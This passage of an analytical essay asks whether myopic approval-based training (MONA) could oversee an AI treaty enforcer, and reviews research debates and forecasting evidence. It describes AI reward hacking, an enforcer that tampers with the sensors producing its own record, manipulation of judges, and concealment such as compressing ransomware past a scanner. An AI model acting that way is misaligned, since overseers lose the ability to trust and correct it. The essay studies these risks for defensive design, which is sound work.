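The two sets of results are compatible. In both, a simulated reader acts on the system's text and the consequences determine the score. In the shopping task, the score measured what the designers wanted, a suitable television at a good price. In the loan task, it rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers were trying to prevent. Seeing results corrects a judge's false expectations about them, but not a bad way of measuring them. The treaty's main measure is a compliance record that the enforcer helps to write.

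Distance in time weakens the case further. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far $N$ steps of hindsight can misstate the difference in value between two AI systems:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. The largest possible difference is the same fraction without $\gamma^{N+1}$, so $\gamma^{N+1}$ is the share that could still be wrong. With weekly steps and $\gamma=0.999$, that share is 95% after a year of hindsight, 59% after ten years and 21% after thirty. A customer learns within days whether a television has 8K resolution, but a year into a permanent ban, nearly all of its results are still unknown.

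Some of the benefit remains if judges see only the immediate result of each action. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah recommended this for an AI that uses a computer, saying it seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. A treaty panel could similarly check that sensors work before scoring their installation, without waiting to see what they record.

Protection from persuasion could also remain, even for predictions about the distant future, because the enforcer's dossier can't influence a simulator that never receives it. But the simulator would need facts from another source. The shopping simulator had a reliable table of every product's features, whereas the treaty's simulator would get many of its facts from the enforcer's own sensors. Nobody could check its predictions about the distant future in time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes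 with many stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

### How wrong the judges can be

If the panel gives up both markets and simulations, it has to accept its own errors. In Farquhar and colleagues' camera task, moderate random errors in the approval were tolerable with a suitable horizon, but approval with very large errors was worse than no approval.

Scoring errors matter more when the options are close. Suppose the full sensor network should score 0.7 and the one with blind spots 0.6, and the panel makes an independent, normally distributed error on each score. The panel ranks them wrongly 8% of the time if its typical error is 0.05, 24% if it is 0.1, and 47% if it is 0.9, which is little better than chance.

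Having more options increases how much the highest score overstates a proposal's quality. If the enforcer can choose among twenty equally good proposals and the typical error is 0.1, the one with the highest score will look about 0.19 better than it is, on average.

Real judges also make systematic errors. Many errors that vary from case to case cancel out over a long training run, but if the panel always underrates boring sites, or always trusts a well-formatted dossier, training teaches the enforcer to exploit the error. Random noise in a grid doesn't test for this, because nobody is trying to produce the errors.

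Heath's pilot came closer by training a judge from examples. The best run had no observed hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, and the agent's average return by the designers' standard was −0.363. An agent that wandered for all fifty moves without pushing in a box would get −0.5, so this one had learned very little.

Strong reward hacking did not return with any of Heath's learned judges, including those trained on more examples or used in longer runs. But Heath notes that the judges may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad. They also learned from examples that already identified the hack, an advantage a treaty panel would lack. Heath suggests trying longer runs and testing approval based on simulated outcomes, with either the judge or the AI finishing the task.

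## Working out who has to predict the long run

Somebody has to predict what an action will lead to, however the panel arrives at its scores. In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training leaves this prediction to people, makes training much harder and offers no clear safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay as an opposing view. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to Ngo in the comments, and the two debated at length.

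### Scoring an email before the reply

One of Ngo's examples is an agent that sends an email. In ordinary RL, a judge who doesn't know whether the email will work can score it 0 and wait. If the reply shows that it worked, the judge rewards the agent then, and training passes some of the credit back to the email. Myopic training passes no credit back, so the judge has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea.

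Suppose the treaty enforcer writes a blunt letter to a defence ministry, asking to see a depot. Under MONA, the panel has to guess how the minister will react to the tone, whereas a panel using ordinary RL would learn within weeks whether the ministry allowed the visit.

Ngo concluded that the judge must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more, because it must foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn to use. Recognising a good result takes much less intelligence. AlphaGo's designers, for example, needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before rewarding it.

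Shah replied that someone has to predict the long run, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on a single action. By default the agent would do it, but people can't trust the agent to choose actions by what people consider good. Either people make the predictions, perhaps with the agent's help, or they find some other way to trust the agent, though Shah knew of no good way to do that.

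Ngo had already granted part of this in his essay. He wrote that waiting for the results of plans that run over years or decades would take far too long, so the feedback has to include predictions either way. His objection is strongest when results arrive within minutes or months. Many of the enforcer's actions have early results, such as a reply from a ministry, but the treaty's parties care about whether the ban still holds in thirty years.

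Someone or something has to predict how new sensors will affect next year's compliance record, and how well that record indicates whether the ban will last. In ordinary RL, the system learns to make the first prediction from experience. Nobody can learn the second from experience in time, so whoever chose the record as the reward guessed it once, at the start. In MONA, the panel guesses both every week. MONA therefore moves the first prediction from the system to people, who were already making the second, longer-range one.

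Shah at first suggested a compromise in which the judge watches a whole run and then scores each action separately. Ngo, who calls this semi-myopia, pointed out that it restores the incentive the short horizon was supposed to remove. If ten weeks of actions mislead the panel into thinking things are going very well in week eleven, it will look back and approve all ten weeks of actions. Shah agreed that a designer who fears manipulation over some number of steps should score the run before it gets that long. The MONA paper rules out the compromise because it requires that approval not depend on observed consequences.

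### Approving of whatever brings berries

Shah's main argument for short-sighted training is that a small error in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards make power useful to the agent, but a person who sees the agent grabbing power can just disapprove.

Ngo considered an agent that collects berries. If it earns a point per berry, it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both lead to more berries. If a judge instead approves of each action to the extent that it will lead to more berries, a judge who predicts well will also approve of gathering resources, and the agent will learn the same habits. Ngo conceded that most ways of giving approval might be safe, but saw no benefit in that if none of the safe ones produces the behaviour people want.

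Shah answered that when the agent tries to take over the world to get more berries, the supervisor disapproves and the agent stops. Ngo replied that a reward can also penalise the agent for taking unauthorised power, if the supervisors are just as able to notice it. Short-sighted training might force them to pay attention, but they could watch an ordinary RL agent just as carefully.

Suppose the treaty's panel is told to score each action by how much it helps preserve the ban, and the enforcer proposes to take over the customs computers in every port. This would make smuggling much harder, so a panel that followed its instructions literally would give the proposal a 9. Real judges would probably object, for reasons that aren't in the instructions. A reward function could have the same effect only if somebody had listed in advance the forms that power can take. A judge can recognise the port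 proposal as a bid for power without a list, so Shah's argument works well for requests that look like one. It doesn't help with a request that looks routine, such as a new file format for sensor data that only the enforcer can read.

Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was over whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Ngo thinks people naturally judge by outcomes. In Shah's experience, they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and start predicting only when something is new. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubts that they work out the results first. Treaty judges could do some of their work this way. They could refuse the port proposal on principle and check a sanction against the treaty's text, but they would need to forecast the results to choose between two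 lawful sanctions.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also has a mathematical argument that approval and reward are interchangeable. In RL, the long-run value of an action, $Q^{*}(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. If $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ an action available there, this value satisfies

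$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

Now take any approval scores $M(s,a)$ and define a reward from them:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

If we substitute this reward into the first equation and write $M$ in place of $Q^{*}$, the term that the reward subtracts cancels the term that the equation adds, leaving $M(s,a)$ on both sides. With bounded scores and $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so $M$ is the long-run value for this reward. Therefore, if both training runs are perfect, a system trained one step at a time on $M$ will choose the same actions as a system trained over the full horizon on $R$.

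A chemical plant that is either watched by sensors or dark makes a small example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and invented scores:

| Plant | Action | Plant next week | Approval | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | Inspect | Watched | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Watched | Remove sensors | Dark | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15 |
| Dark | Reinstall sensors | Watched | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.22 |
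| Dark | Leave it dark | Dark | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05 |

An enforcer that inspects every week collects 0.08 each time, for a discounted total of 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8, which equals the approval for inspecting. If it removes the sensors, reinstalls them a week later and then inspects every week after that, it collects −0.15 − 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.3, which equals the approval for removing them. The approvals in the other two rows also match their discounted totals.

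Ngo concluded from this that a short horizon makes no inherent difference to safety, because the same planning earns high scores in both set-ups. Shah accepted the algebra and wrote that training over a long horizon on a reward converted from human approval wouldn't encourage catastrophe either, but he saw no reason to do it. The approval already shows which actions deserve credit, and the conversion discards this information, so the agent has to work it out again.

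Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument proves too much. If $M$ is filled with random numbers, the formula still produces a reward for which random behaviour is optimal, but nobody would conclude that random behaviour seeks power. Turner thinks that anyone making an argument about approval has to consider how people come up with the scores.

This matters once the scores contain mistakes. Suppose people overrate leaving the plant dark by 0.2 because a week without alarms looks good. If this error is in the approval scores, it raises the score for leaving the plant dark from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for reinstalling the sensors. The enforcer will then leave a dark plant dark, but it won't make a watched plant dark, because inspecting still scores 0.8 and making the plant dark scores 0.3.

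The same error of 0.2 does more damage in a reward that people set directly. Each dark week now gives a reward of 0.15, which adds up to 1.5. Removing the sensors is worth −0.15 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for inspecting, so an ordinary RL agent removes working sensors to get the inflated reward for dark weeks.

The equivalence still holds, because converting the mistaken approval scores would give a different reward. That reward would subtract 0.24 for removing the sensors and add only 0.06 for each dark week, so an agent trained on it would keep inspecting. But people who set rewards directly could make that correction only if they knew about their mistake.

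Ngo allowed for something similar with tampering. If an agent can inflate its feedback at certain steps, ordinary RL gives it a reason to seek out those steps, and myopic training mostly doesn't. He thought this would rarely matter because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its own training code. The treaty enforcer would find a way to tamper more easily because it installs the sensors that produce its own record.

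The example also assumes that the mistake affects only one score. If the panel believes that a quiet record means the ban is safe, and correctly predicts that removing the sensors will lead to quiet weeks, it will give removal the full 1.2. Ngo argued that an error's size should depend on how far the scoring process has gone wrong, rather than on how many situations the error affects. By that measure, one small false belief can distort every score the panel gives.

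### Whether separate approvals add up to a plan

Turner compared two ways of giving an AI the job of making his day fun. If it maximizes an imperfect measure of fun, it may take over the world without making his day fun. If he instead approves of each action he thinks will lead to a fun adventure, the AI becomes dangerous only if many roughly independent approvals happen to combine into a dangerous plan. He thought that possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

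Suppose the enforcer needs ten approvals to make itself irreplaceable, and each time the panel has a 10% chance of wrongly preferring the dangerous step to honest work. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of all ten happening is one in ten billion. If they all follow from one false belief, such as that the enforcer's own reports are the most reliable evidence, and there is a 10% chance that the panel holds it, the chance of all ten is 10%.

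Ngo denied that the approvals are independent, since Turner would be asking the same question about every action. A judge who wants a capable agent has to value actions by how much they help reach good situations, and power helps with that. Turner answered that manipulating a judge is different from seeking power. He expected that maximizing approval might lead to short-term manipulation but not to a long-term pursuit of power. The treaty's parties would have reason to fear both, since if the enforcer misleads the panel about one factory, the panel may miss the stockpile inside it.

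Supervisors can also be manipulated by their own forecasts. Ngo imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel and submits it a paragraph at a time. It plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the later ones, is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction, and gives a slightly higher score. The higher score reinforces the AI's plan to manipulate, even though it has written only one paragraph.

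A supervisor could protect itself by predicting the rest only roughly, but Ngo doubts that a rough prediction is enough to train a capable agent. A supervisor who wants a rocket built has to predict months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need, and persuasion usually needs less precision than engineering. So he thinks that if a forecast is too vague to convey the propaganda, the supervisor probably couldn't use it to reward the agent for choosing the right bolt.

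This worry seems stronger for some of the enforcer's work than for the rest. Engineers can judge a sensor by the ground it covers, without knowing what it will report next year. But the panel may have to imagine a whole negotiation to judge its opening letter, including the best arguments the enforcer could make for being given more authority.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed to an exception in which training rewards a system for matching what its overseer would do, so nobody has to evaluate the consequences of the system's own actions. An enforcer could learn to imitate a human inspectorate this way. Ngo called the point reasonable but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods. The inspectorate would still have to judge which sanctions will last.

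### Byrnes on the price

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, accepts more of the safety case than Ngo does but still rejects the method. He describes a version that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, explained to him. The AI thinks in a closed environment, up to a time limit, and then proposes a step. In a small share of cases, people audit the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training uses the audit's result to adjust only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

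Byrnes agrees that this solves a narrow problem. Without it, an AI might do something slightly power-seeking that nobody notices, score better for it, and go further each time. He grants that the AI would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, even through outright disinformation where the auditors can't check. He considers that much less bad than the AI manipulating people into helping it escape.

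His main complaint is that the safety reduces performance, which he thinks could fall so far that a powerful AI trained this way can't do anything significant. To show how strange such an AI would be, he compares it to an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been wise. Even lazy or corrupt employees care a little about what the recipient will do, but this one cares only as far as the boss can foresee it.

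Such a worker won't use what it has learned on the job unless the auditor has learned it too. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. The question may be excellent, but an auditor from outside the project can't tell. The audit also has to pick that question out from a thousand or a million similar ones that sound just as sensible, or the AI has no reason to choose it. Byrnes thinks such an audit would take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

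Gathering information is even harder to judge, and it is much of what an inspectorate does. Byrnes describes an AI that says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The AI may already know the rules, and the auditors can't check whether it is really unsure. They can only check whether they would be unsure themselves.

Suppose the enforcer may search one of two warehouses. From years of shipping records, it predicts that the first is almost certainly empty and that the second has a 50% chance of hiding something. The panel has not learned from those records and estimates a 30% chance for each, so it scores the two searches alike. The enforcer then proposes whichever search it can describe more persuasively. An enforcer trained on the results of its searches would learn to choose the second warehouse, at least if it were rewarded for finding something.

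Byrnes also objects to losing moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. He warns that his view assumes future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, and may not apply to language models. He also worries that his complaints have good answers that he didn't look hard enough to find.

For a treaty, one answer is that states could pay for a panel, as they already pay for inspectors. If its staff worked on the same cases as the enforcer, they would share much of its knowledge. This comes close to doing the enforcer's job twice, which a company racing its competitors would never accept but a group of states might. However, a state that hides weapons can use an AI trained without the enforcer's limits, so those limits would matter most against the enforcer's most capable opponents.

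In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes still rules out MONA mainly because it would make AI less capable. He adds that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, which limits but may not eliminate long-term power-seeking. Newer training on tasks with checkable answers shares some of MONA's features, but he thinks researchers might give them up as they trade safety for capability. One commenter on the post predicted that rewards would eventually cover a year or ten years of work, since many valuable tasks are hard to break into small pieces. Keeping a ban in force is an extreme example.

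### The burden and the incentive

Ngo and Byrnes are right that MONA gives people a harder job. That is a separate question from whether MONA also removes a danger, because a panel could fail at the job while the danger stayed low.

In the camera grid, Heath's best run with a learned judge showed no reward hacking but little of the intended behaviour. Heath suggests that the main engineering problem is now to build judges that have enough foresight without bringing back reward hacking.

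Training on single steps can also discourage a concealed plan that the judges never think of. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that finds it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the agent is trained against that scanner with ordinary RL, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look better to the judge, even if the judge has never considered compression.

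The enforcer's equivalent is the file format that only it can read. If the panel sees a small drawback and no benefit in the change, it will prefer to leave the files alone, even if it suspects nothing. Ordinary RL would also count the years of clean records that unreadable data makes possible. This protection only requires the judges not to prefer the concealing step to the honest one, which is much easier than making a thirty-year forecast.

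An enforcer that knows more than its judges can get around even this by finding a benefit to offer. It might explain, truthfully, that the new format halves storage costs and prevents a certain kind of data corruption. The step then scores higher than leaving the files alone, so training reinforces it whether or not the enforcer had any plan.

The enforcer's greater knowledge also undermines Shah's claim that small errors in approval are harmless. Errors stay small and scattered when nobody is looking for them, but an enforcer that understands the panel's blind spots can choose proposals the panel will misjudge. Turner's argument is also weaker if the judges learn most of what they know from the enforcer's files, because they will then tend to make the same mistake every week.

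Shah's defence assumed that the overseer, made up of people and AI assistants, was more capable than the agent. He conceded that to train an agent more intelligent than its overseer, people would probably have to judge its actions by their consequences. He also didn't expect short-sighted training to do much better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour beyond what the overseer can check.

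However much the enforcer knows, next year's scores still don't count toward this week's action, so training gives it no direct reason to prepare for them. A system trained this way might come to care about next year anyway, but that is a separate problem.

The gap can also open without any advance in AI. An enforcer that keeps its files will have a record of every inspection since the treaty began, while judges retire and take their experience with them. A judge who joins in year twelve might need months of reading to score a single proposal as well as the enforcer could.

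## Testing whether judges can tell which actions preserve stability

If the judges have to do the long-range predicting, a designer needs evidence that they can. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal on the funding site Manifund, separates "state" forecasts, about what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, about the difference an action makes. Judges have to make impact forecasts to score an action for approval, but according to the proposal, most forecasting research has dealt with state forecasts.

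Suppose the treaty enforcer sends extra inspectors to the states that look most suspicious. Over ten years, 8% of these states break the ban, compared with 2% of the rest. A judge who has learned this pattern will forecast violations accurately, and may also conclude that inspections provoke cheating. But if 16% of the suspicious states would have cheated without the extra inspectors, that conclusion is wrong, because the inspections halved the risk.

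### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Few people have checked forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason, since it can be impossible to tell later whether a vague forecast came true.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used better data. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test explosion. They gave separate estimates for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022, the researchers could score all these forecasts.

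They used the Brier score, $(f-x)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 25-year results were as follows:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score, experts on the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
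| Brier score, always forecasting the true share | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, always forecasting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Experts' average forecast where change came | 72% | 37% |
| Experts' average forecast where it didn't | 9% | 14% |

The nuclear experts beat even a rule that used the true share of changes, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the experts did no better than the other forecasters. A commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key facts. A weapons ban is a similar subject, so the nuclear result is encouraging for a panel of specialists.

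The evidence is thin, though, because the experts' 72% comes from 34 individual forecasts about India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and that the period was calm. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and a panel could take much longer.

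The nuclear war forecasts show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no nuclear war happened. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse on the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73, where lower is better. The true risk could have been as high as 5% a year, since that would still have left a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. A permanent ban also has only one history, so a panel that expected it to hold would appear to have good judgment until the ban failed.

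Judges also have to convert short-run risks into long-run ones. If the chance of an event in one period is $f$ and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A 20% risk over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Most people in the study who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula requires. A panel with the same habit would undervalue actions that reduce a small risk year after year, which is most of what the enforcer does.

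### Models of instability

Statistical models also forecast whether a political order will hold. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied the onset of civil wars and democratic reversals from 1955 to 2003 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Using only a few variables, their model predicted two years in advance which countries would become unstable and which would stay stable, with over 80% accuracy.

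A model this accurate still raises many false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose 4 of 160 countries are heading for collapse, and a model classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will flag about 3 of the 4, along with 31 of the 156 stable countries. A judge who trusted every warning would send help or threats to about ten stable countries for each one in danger.

A later study, summarised by the textbook site PoliSciData, found that the model's accuracy had also fallen significantly since the original validation period of 1995 to 2004. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and the causes of instability seem to have changed. The treaty's judges could become less accurate in the same way without noticing, because habits learned in the ban's first decade would still feel like expertise.

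### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots clearly lost, scoring −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

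ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

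Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus tournaments, whose results point in the same direction, avoid this weakness because their professionals answer the same questions as the machines in the same season.

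A typical question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and all the questions were due to resolve by the end of May. Scores on such questions are little evidence of how well AI forecasters can predict a ban's thirtieth year. The questions were also about what would happen, and seldom about what would change if somebody acted differently. AI forecasters may make good advisers to a panel, but their tournament scores don't measure how well they can forecast an action's impact.

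### Predicting what an action changes

When an experiment has a control group, researchers can score forecasts of its impact by asking people to predict the result before it is known, then comparing the predictions with the result. *Predicting Experimental Results* did this with 208 academic experts and 15 versions of an online experiment. The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

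A treaty panel usually has to choose between actions, and Otis tested a similar choice in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*. The study collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments, on subjects from psychotherapy to vaccination. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would work better, compared with 50% expected by chance. If nine judges each had a 65% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 83% of the time. A panel would gain less from majority voting if its judges all relied on the enforcer's files, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

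People also tend to overestimate effects. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts were too large on average, though the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. In *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, researchers told a random subset of forecasters that a pilot of the trial had found no effect. Forecasters remained too optimistic, and those who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to this information.

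This optimism does little harm when the panel compares two sanctions, since it raises both scores. But when one option is to do nothing, a panel that overrates every intervention will train the enforcer to intervene too often.

The choice of judges affects which mistakes a panel makes. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the households were far less accurate. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, studied proposals to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. Practitioners were better at recognising the proposals that worked, and academics at recognising those that didn't. If this held for treaties, a panel of former inspectors would approve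 more useful actions than a panel of academics, and more useless ones.

In all of these experiments, researchers could check the result, which a treaty panel could rarely do. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* comes much closer to the panel's question. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and how specific policies would change that probability. In 2045 people will know whether the catastrophe happened, but still not how much any of the policies mattered.

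### Prevention that nobody rewards

Voters are also a kind of panel, since they approve or disapprove of an officeholder's actions. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster. On average, they did not respond to spending on preparation, although the researchers estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 in damage.

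Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparation mostly pays for public goods. The benefits of preparation may also arrive after the president has left office. Finally, nobody can observe how bad the flood would have been without the preparations. This last reason matters most for a treaty, because a state that never builds a weapon looks the same whether an inspection deterred it or it never considered building one.

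In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short challenge the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes, and said they would reward candidates for it more than for relief. Ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. They argue that voters may not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news.

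Both findings can be true, because the election study measured votes and the surveys measured preferences. If the main problem is that voters don't hear about preventive actions, a treaty panel should do better than an electorate because it receives a file on every such action, though its judges can know about an action without knowing what it prevented.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a more troubling explanation, because it doesn't require voters to be ignorant or short-sighted. In their mathematical model, voters are fully rational but can't see politicians' motives. These voters know that their leaders spend less on prevention than would be good for the public, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish a leader who spent more.

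A simple example with invented figures shows how distrust can have this effect. The panel thinks there is a 20% chance that its enforcer wants control for its own sake. A sound enforcer would ask for a new sensor network in 30% of weeks, when one is needed, while a power-seeking enforcer would ask in 90%. When a request arrives, the chance that the enforcer is power-seeking rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.3}\approx 43\%$$

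A careful panel might reasonably mark the request down, even though most such requests from a sound enforcer are useful. Training would then teach a sound enforcer to stop asking. Unless the judges could check independently whether the site needed sensors, marking the request down could both protect them from a power-seeking enforcer and weaken the ban.

### Why experience won't correct the judges

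People usually get better at predicting when they see the results. To see how much feedback a treaty panel could expect, suppose that a country's political order has a 1.0% yearly risk of collapsing, and that some action reduces this to 0.8%. Over twenty years, the action lowers the risk of collapse from 18.2% to 14.8%, a reduction most governments would gladly pay for.

To confirm the effect, somebody would have to compare countries that received the action with countries that didn't. The standard formula for the number of country-years needed in each group is

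$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the yearly risks without and with the action. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. With risks of 1.0% and 0.8%, $n$ is about 35,000. If 190 countries were split evenly between the groups, the comparison would take about 370 years.

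Larger effects on more frequent events are much easier to detect:

| Yearly risk without and with the action | Risk over twenty years | Country-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 0.8% | 18.2% and 14.8% | 35,000 |
| 1.0% and 0.5% | 18.2% and 9.5% | 4,700 |
| 10% and 5% | 88% and 64% | 430 |

A shorter comparison could easily mislead. If twenty countries with the action and twenty without it were observed for thirty years (600 country-years per group), the expected number of collapses would be about 5 with the action and 6 without it. About 30% of the time, more countries would collapse in the group with the action, and the panel might conclude that a helpful action does harm.

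Even these figures are optimistic. They are calculated as if actions were assigned at random, but an enforcer sends inspectors where the risk is highest. They also count each country as a separate case. If the question is whether the ban itself survives, there is only one observation a year for the whole world.

Grading the judges on their forecasts wouldn't solve this. A judge who ignored the action and forecast an 18.2% chance of collapse, when the true figure was 14.8%, would have a Brier score only about 0.001 worse on average. The gap between experts and others in the 25-year nuclear forecasts was 0.03, about thirty times as large. Judges could therefore build an excellent forecasting record without understanding how their decisions affect the chance of collapse.

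Discussion among judges is a weak substitute for seeing results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. A treaty panel split over whether sanctions provoke rearmament might also still disagree after months of debate.

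The judges would get useful feedback on some things. Suppose states refuse a tenth of the enforcer's requests for access, and a politer letter halves the refusals. The judges will see the difference after a few hundred letters of each kind, but they won't learn from those letters whether another visit helps the ban.

### A test for a panel

Since the judges can't learn from the treaty in time, a designer would have to test them before relying on their scores. An independent examiner could build the test from past decisions, cases where an action's effect is known, and harmful proposals written for the purpose.

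For the old decisions, the examiner collects files from past inspections, sanctions and arms-control disputes, and removes everything written after the decision. The judges estimate the chance that a specific event will happen by a fixed date. The event must be defined precisely enough that someone who knew the future could answer without asking what the question meant. Many specialists will recognise a famous case even with the names changed, so the examiner should prefer obscure cases and drop any that a judge identifies. If the panel uses AI or web searches, these can also reveal the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of AI forecasting tests, warns that retrieved articles can have the wrong dates.

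The examiner's choice of cases can also determine the result. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that researchers with opposing views take turns proposing questions. If the panel were tested this way, people who expect it to fail would propose half of the cases.

An old file shows what happened after someone acted, but not what would have happened had they acted differently, so it can test only state forecasts. To test impact forecasts, the examiner needs cases with a control group, such as a trial that assigned surprise audits by lottery. The examiner can create more cases by simulating a treaty, running the same decade 35,000 times with a sanction and 35,000 times without it. The difference in outcomes is the right answer. Tetlock and colleagues likewise recommend simulations as a source of true probabilities and fast feedback. However, the simulated governments behave as the examiner believes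 real ones do, so a judge with a better theory of how governments behave could fail the test.

The examiner can also check whether the judges consider the action at all. Two groups of judges receive the same file, except that the enforcer proposes to seal a laboratory in one version and to send a warning letter in the other. If both groups forecast the same future, the action did not affect their forecasts.

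The planted proposals work best in pairs, such as a sensor plan that covers every gate of a chemical plant and a cheaper, better-presented plan that leaves the railway siding unwatched. The examiner slips both into the ordinary workload, some weeks apart, and records which one the panel scores higher. After the panel scores a planted proposal, the examiner withdraws it and keeps its score out of the enforcer's training.

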